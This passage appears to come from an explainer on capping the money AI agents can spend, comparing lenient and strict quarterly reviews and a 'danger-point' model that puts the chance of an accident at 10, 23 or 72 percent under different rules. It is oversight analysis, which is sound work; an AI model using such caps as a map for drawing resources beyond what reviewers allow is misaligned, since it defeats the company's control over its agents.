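The team spends about $196,000 over the year instead of $1.4 million, and the company has to do two full reviews. If the heads of security and finance had been lenient too, the cap would have peaked at about $23,400 after four reviews. That is still far below $142,000, but the cap would keep roughly doubling every quarter.

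A stricter reviewer would make a bigger difference. If reviewers had refused to go above $2,000 at the first review and every later one, the cap would have risen to $1,949 and returned to $1,000 every quarter. In the danger-point model, the chance of crossing the danger point would then be about 10 percent, compared with 23 percent at the $5,000 ceiling and 72 percent without any of these rules.

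Whether a 23 percent chance of an accident is acceptable depends on how bad the accident would be. The rules can keep the cap at $5,000, but the company still has to work out what its agents could do with that much money, ideally before it sets the cap.
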